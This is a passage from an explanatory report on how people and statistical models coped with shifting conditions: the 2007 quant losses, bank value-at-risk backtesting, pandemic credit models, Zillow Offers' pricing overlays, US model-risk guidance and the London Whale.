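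Because funds keep their positions secret, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. Each day, the strategy bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, because such differences tend to reverse. It lost 6.85% from Tuesday 7 August to Thursday 9 August, although the standard deviation of its daily returns in 2006 was 0.52%. On Friday it gained 5.92%.

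Borrowing made real losses larger. As competition reduced profits, funds had taken bigger positions to keep up their returns. By 2006, the simulated strategy needed almost $8 of positions per dollar of capital to earn what $2 had earned in 1998. At $8, it would have lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday. The table applies these returns to a fund that starts Tuesday with $100 million and keeps its positions the same size until the manager sells.

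| What the manager does | Capital on Thursday evening | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all positions | $73 million | $96 million |
| Sells half on Wednesday evening | $78 million | $90 million |
| Sells half on Thursday evening | $73 million | $84 million |
| Sells everything on Thursday evening | $73 million | $73 million |

Many managers cut their positions during the week and missed part of the rebound. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Some managers probably had no choice, because their lenders set limits on risk. The selling also drove prices further against every fund with similar positions, so managers trying to protect themselves probably caused much of Thursday's loss.

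Khandani and Lo think the losses began when at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The strategy then failed because stocks that had fallen one day kept falling the next. This concept shift lasted only a few days, but if it had been permanent, selling would have been the right decision. The losses up to Wednesday evening were consistent with either a temporary or a permanent change, and a manager needed to know who was selling, and why, to tell which it was.

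Experience of an earlier crisis could have misled managers too. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, several funds that traded bonds had to sell in a hurry, but the simulated stock strategy was barely affected. A manager who saw trouble in the mortgage market in July 2007 and remembered 1998 might reasonably have expected stock funds to be safe.

Khandani and Lo at first assumed that some of the professionals involved knew what had happened. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) say instead that even people directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. Using records of individual trades, they estimate that funds had been selling such portfolios since July and that the main sell-off began when the market opened on Monday 6 August. Recognising the signs of this selling took a detailed analysis after the event. Both papers rely on simulations,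 so they cannot show how many real funds sold or how much the selling cost them.

### UBS and the US housing market

Managers at the Swiss bank UBS noticed that conditions had changed and still increased the bank's exposure to the change. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how the bank came to write down about $42.8 billion, mostly on investments linked to US mortgages. About half of the write-down came from the safest-looking slices of bundled mortgage debt, which were first in line for repayment and had the highest credit rating.

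Managers in UBS's fixed-income business saw signs that the US housing market was deteriorating but remained convinced that their strategies carried little risk. Some competitors began reducing their exposure in the third quarter of 2006, but UBS kept more of these slices in the first half of 2007, until it held $50 billion of them. In late May, the business drafted a plan for further growth that would have required much higher risk limits.

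The managers had not worked out what falling house prices meant for their own positions. They trusted the credit ratings, the bank's hedges and its risk controls, and assumed they could easily sell the investments. The commission found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. It also cautioned against hindsight, since almost all other market participants made the same errors and supervisors also failed to see the risks in time.

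### Value-at-risk before and during the financial crisis

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading positions, usually in one day. At the 99% level, the loss should exceed VaR on 1% of days, or two or three days a year. Each such day is called an "exception". Many banks estimate VaR by historical simulation. They calculate what today's positions would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, then pick the loss that only 1% of those days exceeded.

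This method reacts slowly. Three years contain about 750 trading days, so VaR is roughly the eighth-largest loss among them. If a crisis brings a day worse than any in the record, the old seventh-largest loss becomes the eighth-largest, and VaR barely rises. VaR becomes one of the crisis losses only after about eight such days.

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) compared VaR with daily trading results at five large US banks, three of which used standard historical simulation. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and at the four banks with full data VaR was about twice as high as it needed to be. During the crisis, exceptions occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, 5% at a fourth and 10%, or 25 days a year, at the fifth. VaR took months to rise, and the banks took about a month, on average, to add new market data to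 their models.

The models therefore overstated risk before the crisis and understated it during the crisis. A risk manager checking the record in early 2007 would have found good evidence that VaR was too high, though part of the gap arose because the trading results included fees. Lowering VaR to fit that evidence would have increased the errors in the following months. In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran also found that large international banks overstated VaR before and after the crisis, but their results for the crisis itself were mixed.

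Counting exceptions did not show which banks were in most danger either. The trade press article *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reports that UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. A correct model would have produced more than 20 over those nine years, so UBS's VaR had probably been too high for most of that time. Lehman Brothers reported three exceptions at the 95% level, almost exactly what a correct model would produce in a quarter, and went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that exceptions do not help predict bank failures. VaR covers only trading losses, and a bank can also fail because its lenders stop lending to it.

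Some banks acknowledged the problem and began to fix it. Merrill Lynch admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would revise its models to allow for assets moving together more closely.

A formula could have made part of the correction sooner. O'Brien and Szerszen tested GARCH models, which raise their estimates as soon as a bank's daily results become more volatile. These models still produced too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' own models did, and the exceptions did not cluster. However, the GARCH models raised their estimates too much after single large losses and could not show which positions were risky. The study has no data on whether managers distrusted VaR and relied on their own judgment, so it tests the banks' models more than the people who used them.

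### The market crash of March 2020

On 6 February 2020, shortly before the COVID-19 crash, the US Federal Reserve published hypothetical scenarios for testing whether banks could survive a severe crisis. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) compares the harshest scenario with what markets did in the first quarter.

| Market | Severe scenario | Largest move in early 2020 |
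|---|---|---|
| US stocks (S&P 500) | −26% | −34% |
| Interest rate on 10-year US government bonds | −0.60 points | −1.34 points |
| Extra interest on five-year municipal bonds | +0.28 points | +2.15 points |
| Cost of insuring investment-grade company debt | +433% | +247% |
| Commercial mortgage bonds | −44% | −12% |

The scenario was far too mild for municipal bonds and far too harsh for commercial mortgages. This does not make it a failure, since it was a test and not a forecast, but a bank that had adjusted its models to match it would have badly undercorrected some and badly overcorrected others.

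The nine most important US banks had 57 exceptions in that quarter, about 10 times as many as correct models would have produced. Normally, a large number of exceptions automatically raises the capital a bank must hold. US regulators first suspended the increase and later disregarded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March, which spared banks about $3.3 billion in capital, or 9% of what the rules would have required for market risk. In its *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020), the Bank of England let banks offset the increase by holding less capital against other risks.

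US regulators judged that unusual markets, not bad models, had caused the exceptions. Abboud and colleagues support this by testing six simple models on a mix of stocks and bonds. The models had 6 to 11 exceptions, while the banks averaged 6.3 on more complicated portfolios. This shows that a better model would have been hard to find, but the banks' VaR was still too low.

At least part of the error seems to have been predictable. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) finds that exceptions in the previous 10 business days predicted further exceptions, and did so more strongly during the pandemic. A risk manager who raised VaR after the first few exceptions would have moved it in the right direction. Abboud and colleagues also suggest that the relation between one day's shock and the next day's volatility had changed, which would be a concept shift. Their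 estimate of its strength rose from 0.29 to 0.39 in March, but the standard errors are 0.07 and 0.11, so the rise may be due to chance.

The regulators also based their decision on its likely effects outside the models. They feared that banks would lend less if capital requirements rose while the banks were losing money. The largest banks did lose money on positions they already held, but they more than made up for it with new trades during the day. The BloombergQuint opinion column *Investment Banks Get a Coronavirus Trading Pass* criticised the relief partly because Wall Street banks had just had their best quarter for trading in eight years. It is hard to tell whether the relief kept banks lending, because regulators in the euro zone, Switzerland and Canada loosened their rules too, leaving few places for comparison.

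### Credit models in the pandemic

Lenders had less information to act on than traders, because a loan can take years to go bad. In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. About 35% reported that their models performed worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*), so roughly nine banks gave this answer.

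The survey did not measure how much accuracy the models had lost, and the published results do not show whether staff or monitoring software noticed the loss first. Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were big changes in the economy, such as rising unemployment and agreements that let borrowers postpone mortgage payments. They say traditional models also needed recalibrating.

A credit model trained on earlier recessions will predict that people who lose their jobs often default. Government income support and postponed loan payments can weaken that relation. The table uses invented figures for a bank with 10,000 borrowers. The bank's model predicts that 20% of unemployed borrowers and 1% of the others will default, but with support, only 5% of unemployed borrowers default.

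| | Unemployed borrowers | Defaults among them | Defaults among the others | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 400 | 80 | 96 | 176 |
| Recession, as the model predicts it | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Recession with government support | 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 140 |

Anyone at the bank can see that unemployment has more than doubled. A cautious manager might conclude that the model is too optimistic and raise its prediction by half, to 435 defaults, which is three times the true number. Halving the model's original prediction would bring it to 145, almost exactly right. But if the government ended its support early and the old default rates returned, the bank would have prepared for only half of its losses. The manager needs to predict what the government will do, and knowing the borrowers well does little to help.

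Another model at the same bank could be wrong in the opposite direction if it relies on missed payments to identify borrowers in trouble. Borrowers allowed to postpone payments have not missed any, so the model may rate them as safe even if they have lost their income. The UK government fully guaranteed Bounce Back Loans to businesses, and lenders did not check whether borrowers were creditworthy, so banks also acquired customers whom their models might have rejected.

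Banks can respond to such problems with an overlay, a human adjustment to a model's output for a whole portfolio or class of loans. Many banks used overlays during the pandemic to calculate loan-loss provisions, the money they set aside for loans they expect to go bad. For example, a bank might accept its model's loss estimate for most borrowers but raise it by 30% for restaurants and hotels. This would account for lockdowns, which were absent from the model's data, but would treat a takeaway with rising sales the same as a hotel with no guests. The bank could then repeat the mistake of participants in the experiments by DiSorbo and colleagues, who made corrections that were too similar across different kinds of cases.

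Supervisors gave banks more freedom over provisions, which made these judgments more important. In *Supervisory Responses to the Impact of Covid19 on Credit Quality*, Briault advised banks to classify loans borrower by borrower, and advised supervisors to closely monitor how much the results depended on the banks' own assumptions.

It is unclear whether overlays brought provisions closer to actual losses. To find out, researchers would need each bank's estimate before the overlay, the size of the overlay, and the losses that followed. Even then, a bank that set aside too much might have made a reasonable decision, because in 2020 nobody knew how long government support would last. One recession is also a small sample, since every bank faced the same pandemic and similar policies.

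### Do people or models do better over time?

Comparisons of investment funds show no clear advantage for human judgment. In *Man vs. machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared rule-based hedge funds with funds whose managers use their own discretion, and found that the two performed similarly between 1996 and 2014 after statistical adjustment. They disclose that three of the four researchers had ties to Man Group, an investment company that runs rule-based funds. An average over 19 years could also hide a difference in crises.

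Studies of how mutual funds perform in recessions disagree. Earlier research in the United States found that stock funds do better in downturns, which could happen if managers adapt to changing conditions. Fink, Raatz and Weigert (2015), in *Do Mutual Funds Outperform During Recessions?*, tested this in 16 other countries or markets and found that funds did worse. These results cover mutual funds as a group, so they do not isolate the effect of human judgment.

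Experiments in lending allow a clearer comparison between people and models. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. If people's main strength were spotting unusual facts, they should have done best on complex loans. Conflicts of interest may partly explain the algorithm's advantage, which was larger where underwriters had more reason to put their own interests first.

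Lenders did better when they could adjust a model's recommendation. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that sells credit scores to lenders and gave a random half of the lenders a slider to adjust the score using their own judgment. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that late payments fell more and customers placed larger orders when lenders departed from the model's recommended credit limit. The lenders chose when to depart from it, so they may have done it mainly where they knew something useful. The experiment also took place before the pandemic.

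More recent studies help explain when such adjustments work. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well an owner runs a shop. They added less when they had conflicts of interest. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

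Soft information could also be valuable in a recession. A loan officer might learn that a café has lost its office customers but signed a contract to supply a hospital, and rightly approve a loan that the model would reject. But this would not tell her whether the model is overestimating or underestimating defaults among the bank's other 9,999 borrowers.

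## What did human price adjustments do at Zillow Offers?

In 2021, managers at Zillow, a US property website, concluded that a model was pricing houses too low across the whole market, and they raised the company's offers. Within months, Zillow was paying more for homes than it expected to sell them for, and in November it closed Zillow Offers, its home-buying business.

Most of the public detail about these adjustments comes from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which shareholders filed against Zillow. Its allegations rely on five anonymous former employees and on news articles that quote others. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud, and the case has not gone to trial.

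### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow Offers, which opened in 2018, bought homes, repaired them and resold them. According to the complaint, pricing usually began with the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of a home's current value. Pricing analysts adjusted this figure. Zillow then used other models' estimates of how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime to set an initial offer. If the owner was interested, an inspector visited, and Zillow subtracted repair costs to reach a final offer.

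Owners could postpone the closing date by up to 90 days, and repairs and resale took more time, so Zillow was often predicting a price several months ahead. It had little room for error because it meant to earn money from fees and aimed to keep its average return on the homes between −2% and +2%, or $7,000 either way on a $350,000 home. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate's median error as 7.26% for homes not on the market, which means that for half of them the estimate was off by more than that, or about $25,000 at that price. According to Fortune (2022), Zillow said that most of the homes it bought had not yet been listed.

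Analysts and inspectors could correct some of these errors, and the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over thousands of homes. But a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every home in the same direction.

### Raising the offers

In early 2021, Zillow's price forecast was too low. The company bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, fewer than it had planned, and earned an average of 5.5% before interest on the homes it sold. A former data scientist told the shareholders' lawyers that the company had concluded it was underestimating how fast prices were rising. Owners were turning down its low offers, and its largest competitor, Opendoor, was pulling ahead. The complaint quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a senior vice president called the situation "code red".

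This was a concept shift because a house of the same size in the same place now sold for more. Managers noticed it because total profits were too high and total purchases too low, and they correctly identified its direction.

Zillow responded with "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up. According to the complaint, Zillow's software began adding money to the prices that the algorithm and the analysts had produced, much as banks add overlays to their loan-loss models. The table combines Zillow's purchase figures with the former employees' accounts of these additions.

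| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Alleged additions to offers |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | From about March, on roughly 10% of offers and often around $10,000 |
| April to June | 3,805 | A first general overlay around the start of June, averaging about 4% |
| July to September | 9,680 | Overlays averaging 7% to 8% in total by July, and additions to 90% of offers by September |

Zillow's own figures give a rough check on the size of the correction. If the company had paid 4% more for the homes it sold in the first quarter, its return would have fallen from 5.5% to about 1.5%, within its target range. If it had paid 7% to 8% more, it would have lost about 2%, at the edge of the range, even with the same rise in home prices. The first general overlay therefore looks reasonable, but the later ones left almost no room for price growth to slow.

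Zillow may also have corrected for the same shift twice. In June it launched a new version of the Zestimate, designed to react faster to market trends. If the new version already raised prices to match the boom, the overlays raised them again.

### What the analysts noticed

One former analyst recalled valuing a home at $800,000 and seeing the software add $75,000. He could change other numbers in his spreadsheet, but not the added amount. He told his manager that the additions were distorting prices, and she never followed up. Other analysts complained on an internal message channel, where the machine learning team insisted that the system was working correctly. The data scientist asked his superior whether Zillow was worried about overpaying and was told that the company was now willing to take more risk.

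If these accounts are accurate, front-line staff recognised a systematic error within months, without waiting for hundreds of outcomes. They had advantages that a nurse with a sepsis alert lacks. Each analyst had already worked out a price, and the spreadsheet separately showed the amount added to it for every home.

But the analysts may not have been right from the start. Some of their complaints date from spring, when prices were still rising quickly and Zillow had recently been offering too little. The former analyst also had a reason to dislike the additions, because Zillow judged his performance partly on the accuracy of his valuations. He later reviewed homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and always concluded they would have sold at his own price. However, a lower price makes almost any home easier to sell, and these reviews left out the homes that had sold quickly.

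### The market slows

Zillow's purchases peaked after demand had started to cool. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reports a Bank of America analysis of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000. In May 2021, sales of these homes were 48% higher than a year earlier, but by autumn the increase was only about 3%. These figures count sales, so they do not show that prices fell.

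Repairs added to the time between buying and reselling a home. According to the complaint, Zillow deducted less for repairs to make its final offers more attractive, and cut what it paid contractors, some of whom then refused the work. Business Insider reported that holding a home cost Zillow about $225 a day. At that rate, a 60-day delay would cost $13,500, or almost 4% of the price of a $350,000 home, and the home's market price could change during those two months.

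In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 18 October it stopped signing contracts to buy more, citing a backlog of repairs. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400. It reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it had bought that quarter. The Homes segment, which was mostly Zillow Offers, lost $422 million before tax in the quarter and, as Zillow later reported, $881 million over the year.

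Kahn reports that Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the roughly 18,000 homes it owned or had agreed to buy. These losses are slightly smaller than the alleged overlays of 7% to 8%, which fits the claim that the overlays caused them. The losses would also fit a forecast that missed the slowdown and overestimated prices by a similar amount.

Bank of America's analysts also looked at more than 300 homes Zillow was trying to sell, and found that asking prices averaged 2% less than Zillow had paid. In Austin the gap was 7%. This sample probably makes the purchases look worse than they were, because the homes Zillow had priced well were more likely to have sold already.

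The November estimate of the losses may have been too pessimistic. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than it had projected.

### The lawsuit

Shareholders sued on 16 November 2021, claiming that executives had credited the surge in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand while hiding the overlays. Zillow argued that it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" of the business from the first day (Law360, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*). A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in December 2022 and let the shareholders sue as a group in August 2024. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the 2024 decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026.

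Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). Insurance was to cover about $48 million, and the agreement still needed a judge's approval. If the judge approves it, the allegations will not go to trial. Even a trial would mainly have determined whether Zillow misled investors, not whether the overlays were a mistake when managers introduced them.

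### Sellers choose which offers to accept

A company that buys homes can overpay even if its offers are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept the offers that are too high. Economists call this adverse selection. An owner may know about a damp basement or a noisy neighbour that the model has no data on. Such facts are "broken legs" in Meehl's sense, but here the seller knows them rather than the buyer.

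The table uses invented figures for 300 homes, each actually worth $300,000.

| Offer | Owners who receive it | Owners who accept | Company's gain or loss per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285,000 | 100 | 10 | +$15,000 |
| $300,000 | 100 | 30 | $0 |
| $315,000 | 100 | 60 | −$15,000 |

The average offer is exactly right, but the company pays an average of $307,500 for the 100 homes it buys, which is 2.5% too much. Suppose it then adds $15,000 to every offer, and the share of owners who accept rises to 30%, 60% and 80%. It now buys 170 homes, 70% more than before, and overpays by an average of about $19,400, or 6.5%. The total overpayment more than quadruples, from $750,000 to $3.3 million.

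Adverse selection also weakens a test Zillow used to show its accuracy. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer said that when owners declined an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. In the invented example, the 200 offers owners declined before the increase average $296,250. A company checking only those offers would conclude that it was bidding 1.25% too little, even though it was overpaying for the homes it bought.

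Adverse selection cannot explain all of Zillow's 2021 results, since it presumably also affected the first quarter, when the company earned more than it wanted. Rapidly rising prices can hide the resulting overpayments until price growth slows, because a home bought for 2.5% too much may be worth more than its purchase price a few months later.

### Model failure or human failure?

Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow also said that a business large enough to be profitable would need too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research company Zonda, also blamed forecasting, saying in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models".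 Employees who spoke to Business Insider blamed managers for being too eager to buy.

Neither explanation fits the whole year. The model's known error in early 2021 was pricing homes too low, and Zillow began to overpay only after it raised its offers. But managers were right that the model had fallen behind the market. The evidence best fits an explanation in which people corrected for one shift, went too far, and kept the correction in place when the market changed again. The data scientist believed Project Ketchup unofficially ended around August, once Zillow was on course to meet its purchasing target, but did not think the company had removed the overlays. The analyst said additions continued until November.

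It is unclear how much of the adjustment was human judgment. The analyst believed that the additions he saw reflected the machine learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, though he could not give a specific basis for this. If he was right, part of the overpayment came from a model's error. The data scientist instead described a management decision to price aggressively, and said that Zillow had not changed its algorithms to raise its offers. To separate human judgment from model error, researchers would need each home's price before the addition, the amount added and the eventual sale price, but the complaint contains only scattered examples.

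The purchasing target probably made the error harder to correct. A dashboard that staff updated daily showed managers a missed target when offers were too low, but it showed success when offers were too high. The losses from overpaying appeared only when Zillow tried to resell the homes months later. The analysts were best placed to see the overpayment. They could criticise the prices, but they could not change the additions themselves and lacked the standing to make others do so. Bank regulators treat such standing as part of "effective challenge".

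Zillow's competitors lost less during the slowdown. Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021, more than Zillow did, yet its net loss for the second half of the year was about $248 million, while Zillow's Homes segment lost $764 million before tax. The full-year gap was much narrower because heavy first-half losses brought Opendoor's net loss for 2021 to about $662 million. Offerpad, a smaller company, made a small profit that year. The companies bought different homes on different terms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the market alone did not cause losses on Zillow's scale. Barton's doubts about the business still had some basis, since Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion and Offerpad about $150 million in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply.

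## How do bank rules organise the questioning of models?

US bank regulators have tried to give people who question models the standing that Zillow's analysts lacked. They want banks to question models through an organised process, with assigned staff, regular tests and authority to act on the results. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this approach in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. They replaced it with looser guidance in April 2026 but kept its central idea.

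### Effective challenge

Bank rules call this questioning effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the critics did not build the model and the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means technical skill, and critics who validate models should also know the business that uses them. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers.

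The agencies told banks to seek criticism of a model from outside the business that uses it, because they did not expect its users alone to question it enough. Users know the business well, but they tend to question only the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". They may also assume that a model works because the results look good.

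This bias affects which shifts people notice. Loan officers soon complain when a credit model starts to overestimate risk, because it turns away good customers. If it starts to underestimate risk, it approves more loans and the officers meet their targets, so nobody has a reason to object until borrowers default. Hospital staff likewise reported surges in alerts but not missing alerts, although missing alerts were also harder to see.

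### What each check could catch

Validation means checking that a model performs as intended. It starts before the model's first use, and people who neither built nor use the model should do most of it. They examine its assumptions, test it with extreme inputs, and check whether its training data resemble the bank's own customers. This could catch a covariate shift before it does harm, for example when a bank wants to use a mortgage model in a region missing from the training data. In 2019, validators could also have prepared for a concept shift by asking how a credit model would perform if the government supported people who lost their jobs, though few would probably have thought to ask.

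SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The quantitative funds' losses of August 2007 came and largely reversed within a week, so an annual review could easily miss such an episode. Banks also need ongoing monitoring, in which staff check whether products, customers or markets have changed, whether the right data are reaching the model, and whether its results agree with those of another model. Banks often use a statistic called the population stability index to check for changes in the mix of customers. Checking the data might have caught the false zeros behind the child-welfare scores in Allegheny County.

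Comparing a model with another helps only if the two have different weaknesses. Two credit models trained on the same pre-pandemic loans could make similar wrong predictions. The agencies warned that a close match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened, so it can reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. For loans, this can take years. The agencies told banks to add early-warning measures, such as the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in the first few months, but not to substitute them for outcomes analysis. A shift can distort these measures too, as postponed payments did during the pandemic.

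SR 11-7 also told banks to record overrides, examine the reasons for them and track how they turned out. If the override rate is high, or overrides consistently improve on the model, the model often needs revision. Suppose a model predicts a 12% default rate for a group of applicants whom the bank would normally reject. Loan officers approve 100 of them anyway, and only 5 default. The officers may have picked the safest applicants, or the model may now overestimate the risk of the whole group. To find out which, the bank would need to estimate how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, for example by lending to a small random sample of them.

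The agencies wanted a bank's risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use if these checks revealed a problem. Michigan's governance committee had that authority, but its nurses did not.

### The Basel backtest

Outcomes analysis works fastest in trading, where results arrive daily. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of supervisors, set out a standard test in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). It applies to banks that use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to calculate how much capital they need. Each quarter, a bank counts how many of the last 250 trading days were exceptions, meaning days when it lost more than its 99% VaR. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, where it faces no penalty. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where it usually has to hold more capital. Ten or more put it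 in the red zone, where supervisors presume the model is faulty.

If each day has the same probability *p* of an exception, and the days are independent, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution:

P(k exceptions) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a sound model, p is 0.01, so the probability of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The probabilities of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five probabilities add up to 89.2%, so a sound model falls outside the green zone 10.8% of the time by chance.

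The table extends the calculation to faulty models, using probabilities from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. True coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within VaR.

| True coverage | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
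| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model with 98% coverage instead of 99% sets VaR about 12% too low. It still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 banks, 90 with sound models and 10 with models that have 98% coverage. About ten sound models and six faulty ones would leave the green zone, so most warnings would be false, and four faulty models would pass.

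The test is even weaker when a model has only recently gone wrong. Suppose a model is sound for 190 days, and then a shift raises the daily probability of an exception from 1% to 4%. After another 60 days, the expected number of exceptions is 1.9 + 2.4 = 4.3, and the model has a 57% chance of still being green. If the daily probability had been 4% all year, the chance of being green would be under 3%.

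Counting exceptions also doesn't reveal when a model overstates risk, because supervisors treat zero exceptions the same as four. The US banks whose VaR was about twice as high as necessary before 2007 would have stayed in the green zone.

Because the count is so uncertain, the 1996 framework left room for judgment in the yellow zone. Banks had to document and explain each exception, and could avoid the penalty by showing that their models were sound. Possible explanations include wrong data about the bank's positions, errors in the calculation, bad luck and unexpected market moves, and a bank that wants to avoid a penalty has a reason to prefer the last two.

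The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also anticipated distribution shift. It noted that a major change in markets could produce many exceptions for a single reason. Supervisors might then require a bank to update its model quickly instead of penalising it, but the Committee wanted to allow this only in "the most extraordinary circumstances". US regulators made a similar judgment about the exceptions of March 2020.

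The current version, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber. The capital multiplier can still rise by at most one third, now from 1.5 to 2 instead of from 3 to 4. Banks must now also test individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year can no longer use the bank's own model to set its capital. Desk-level tests could expose a faulty desk whose losses are hidden in the bank's overall result.

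### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a large staff for checking risk models but still lost more than $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades that became known as the London Whale. The trades began less than a year after the agencies issued SR 11-7. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee that investigated the trades, summarised its findings in a letter to regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). Traders in the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office used credit derivatives to bet on the creditworthiness of companies. Between January and March 2012, they tripled their portfolio from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

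In January, the office was over its VaR limit. Its analysts had concluded that the VaR model overstated risk, and the office hurriedly switched to a new one, according to an extract from the Senate report in Common Dreams (2013). Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which also summarises the report, states that the new model halved the calculated risk overnight.

CFO reports that a risk committee approved the new model, although staff calculated its results on spreadsheets that an internal review group described as "error prone". An overworked employee also pasted the wrong figures into a spreadsheet, according to Fortune (2013). JPMorgan had reversed the change of model by the time it filed its quarterly report in May, according to a news report quoted by Better Markets.

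At the end of February, another model estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion over a year in a worst case, an increase of more than 300% in under seven weeks. According to Levin's letter, a senior risk manager called the result "garbage". The head of the research group that had built the model defended it, pointing out that the office had added $33 billion of new derivatives during those weeks. Levin argues that the bank could still have prevented the very large trades of late March if it had heeded the warning.

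The estimate of $6.3 billion was close to the loss of $6.2 billion, which makes the model look more precise than it was. The estimate was a loss that the office should exceed only 1% of the time, not a forecast, and the traders kept changing the portfolio afterwards. But the estimate had risen so quickly that it deserved an investigation whether or not the figure was right.

Managers at JPMorgan received regular reports that the portfolio had exceeded its risk limits, but they mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The bank's investigation found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the Chief Investment Office, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job, *CFO* reports. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept pace with the trading. *Fortune* quotes a critic who thought the bank had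 set up the investigation to avoid damaging findings, and notes that much of the blame fell on junior staff and executives who had already left.

Outside supervision did not make up for these weaknesses. The Senate report also criticised the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

The case is better evidence of what happens when people have reasons to prefer one answer than of whether they notice distribution shift. Credit markets were fairly calm, and the risk grew mainly because traders changed what they owned. Senior managers had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs, so lower risk estimates were welcome. Staff readily questioned models, but mostly those that gave high estimates, much as the agencies had warned. The research group had the competence to defend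 its model, and apparently enough independence, but it lacked the influence to stop the trades.

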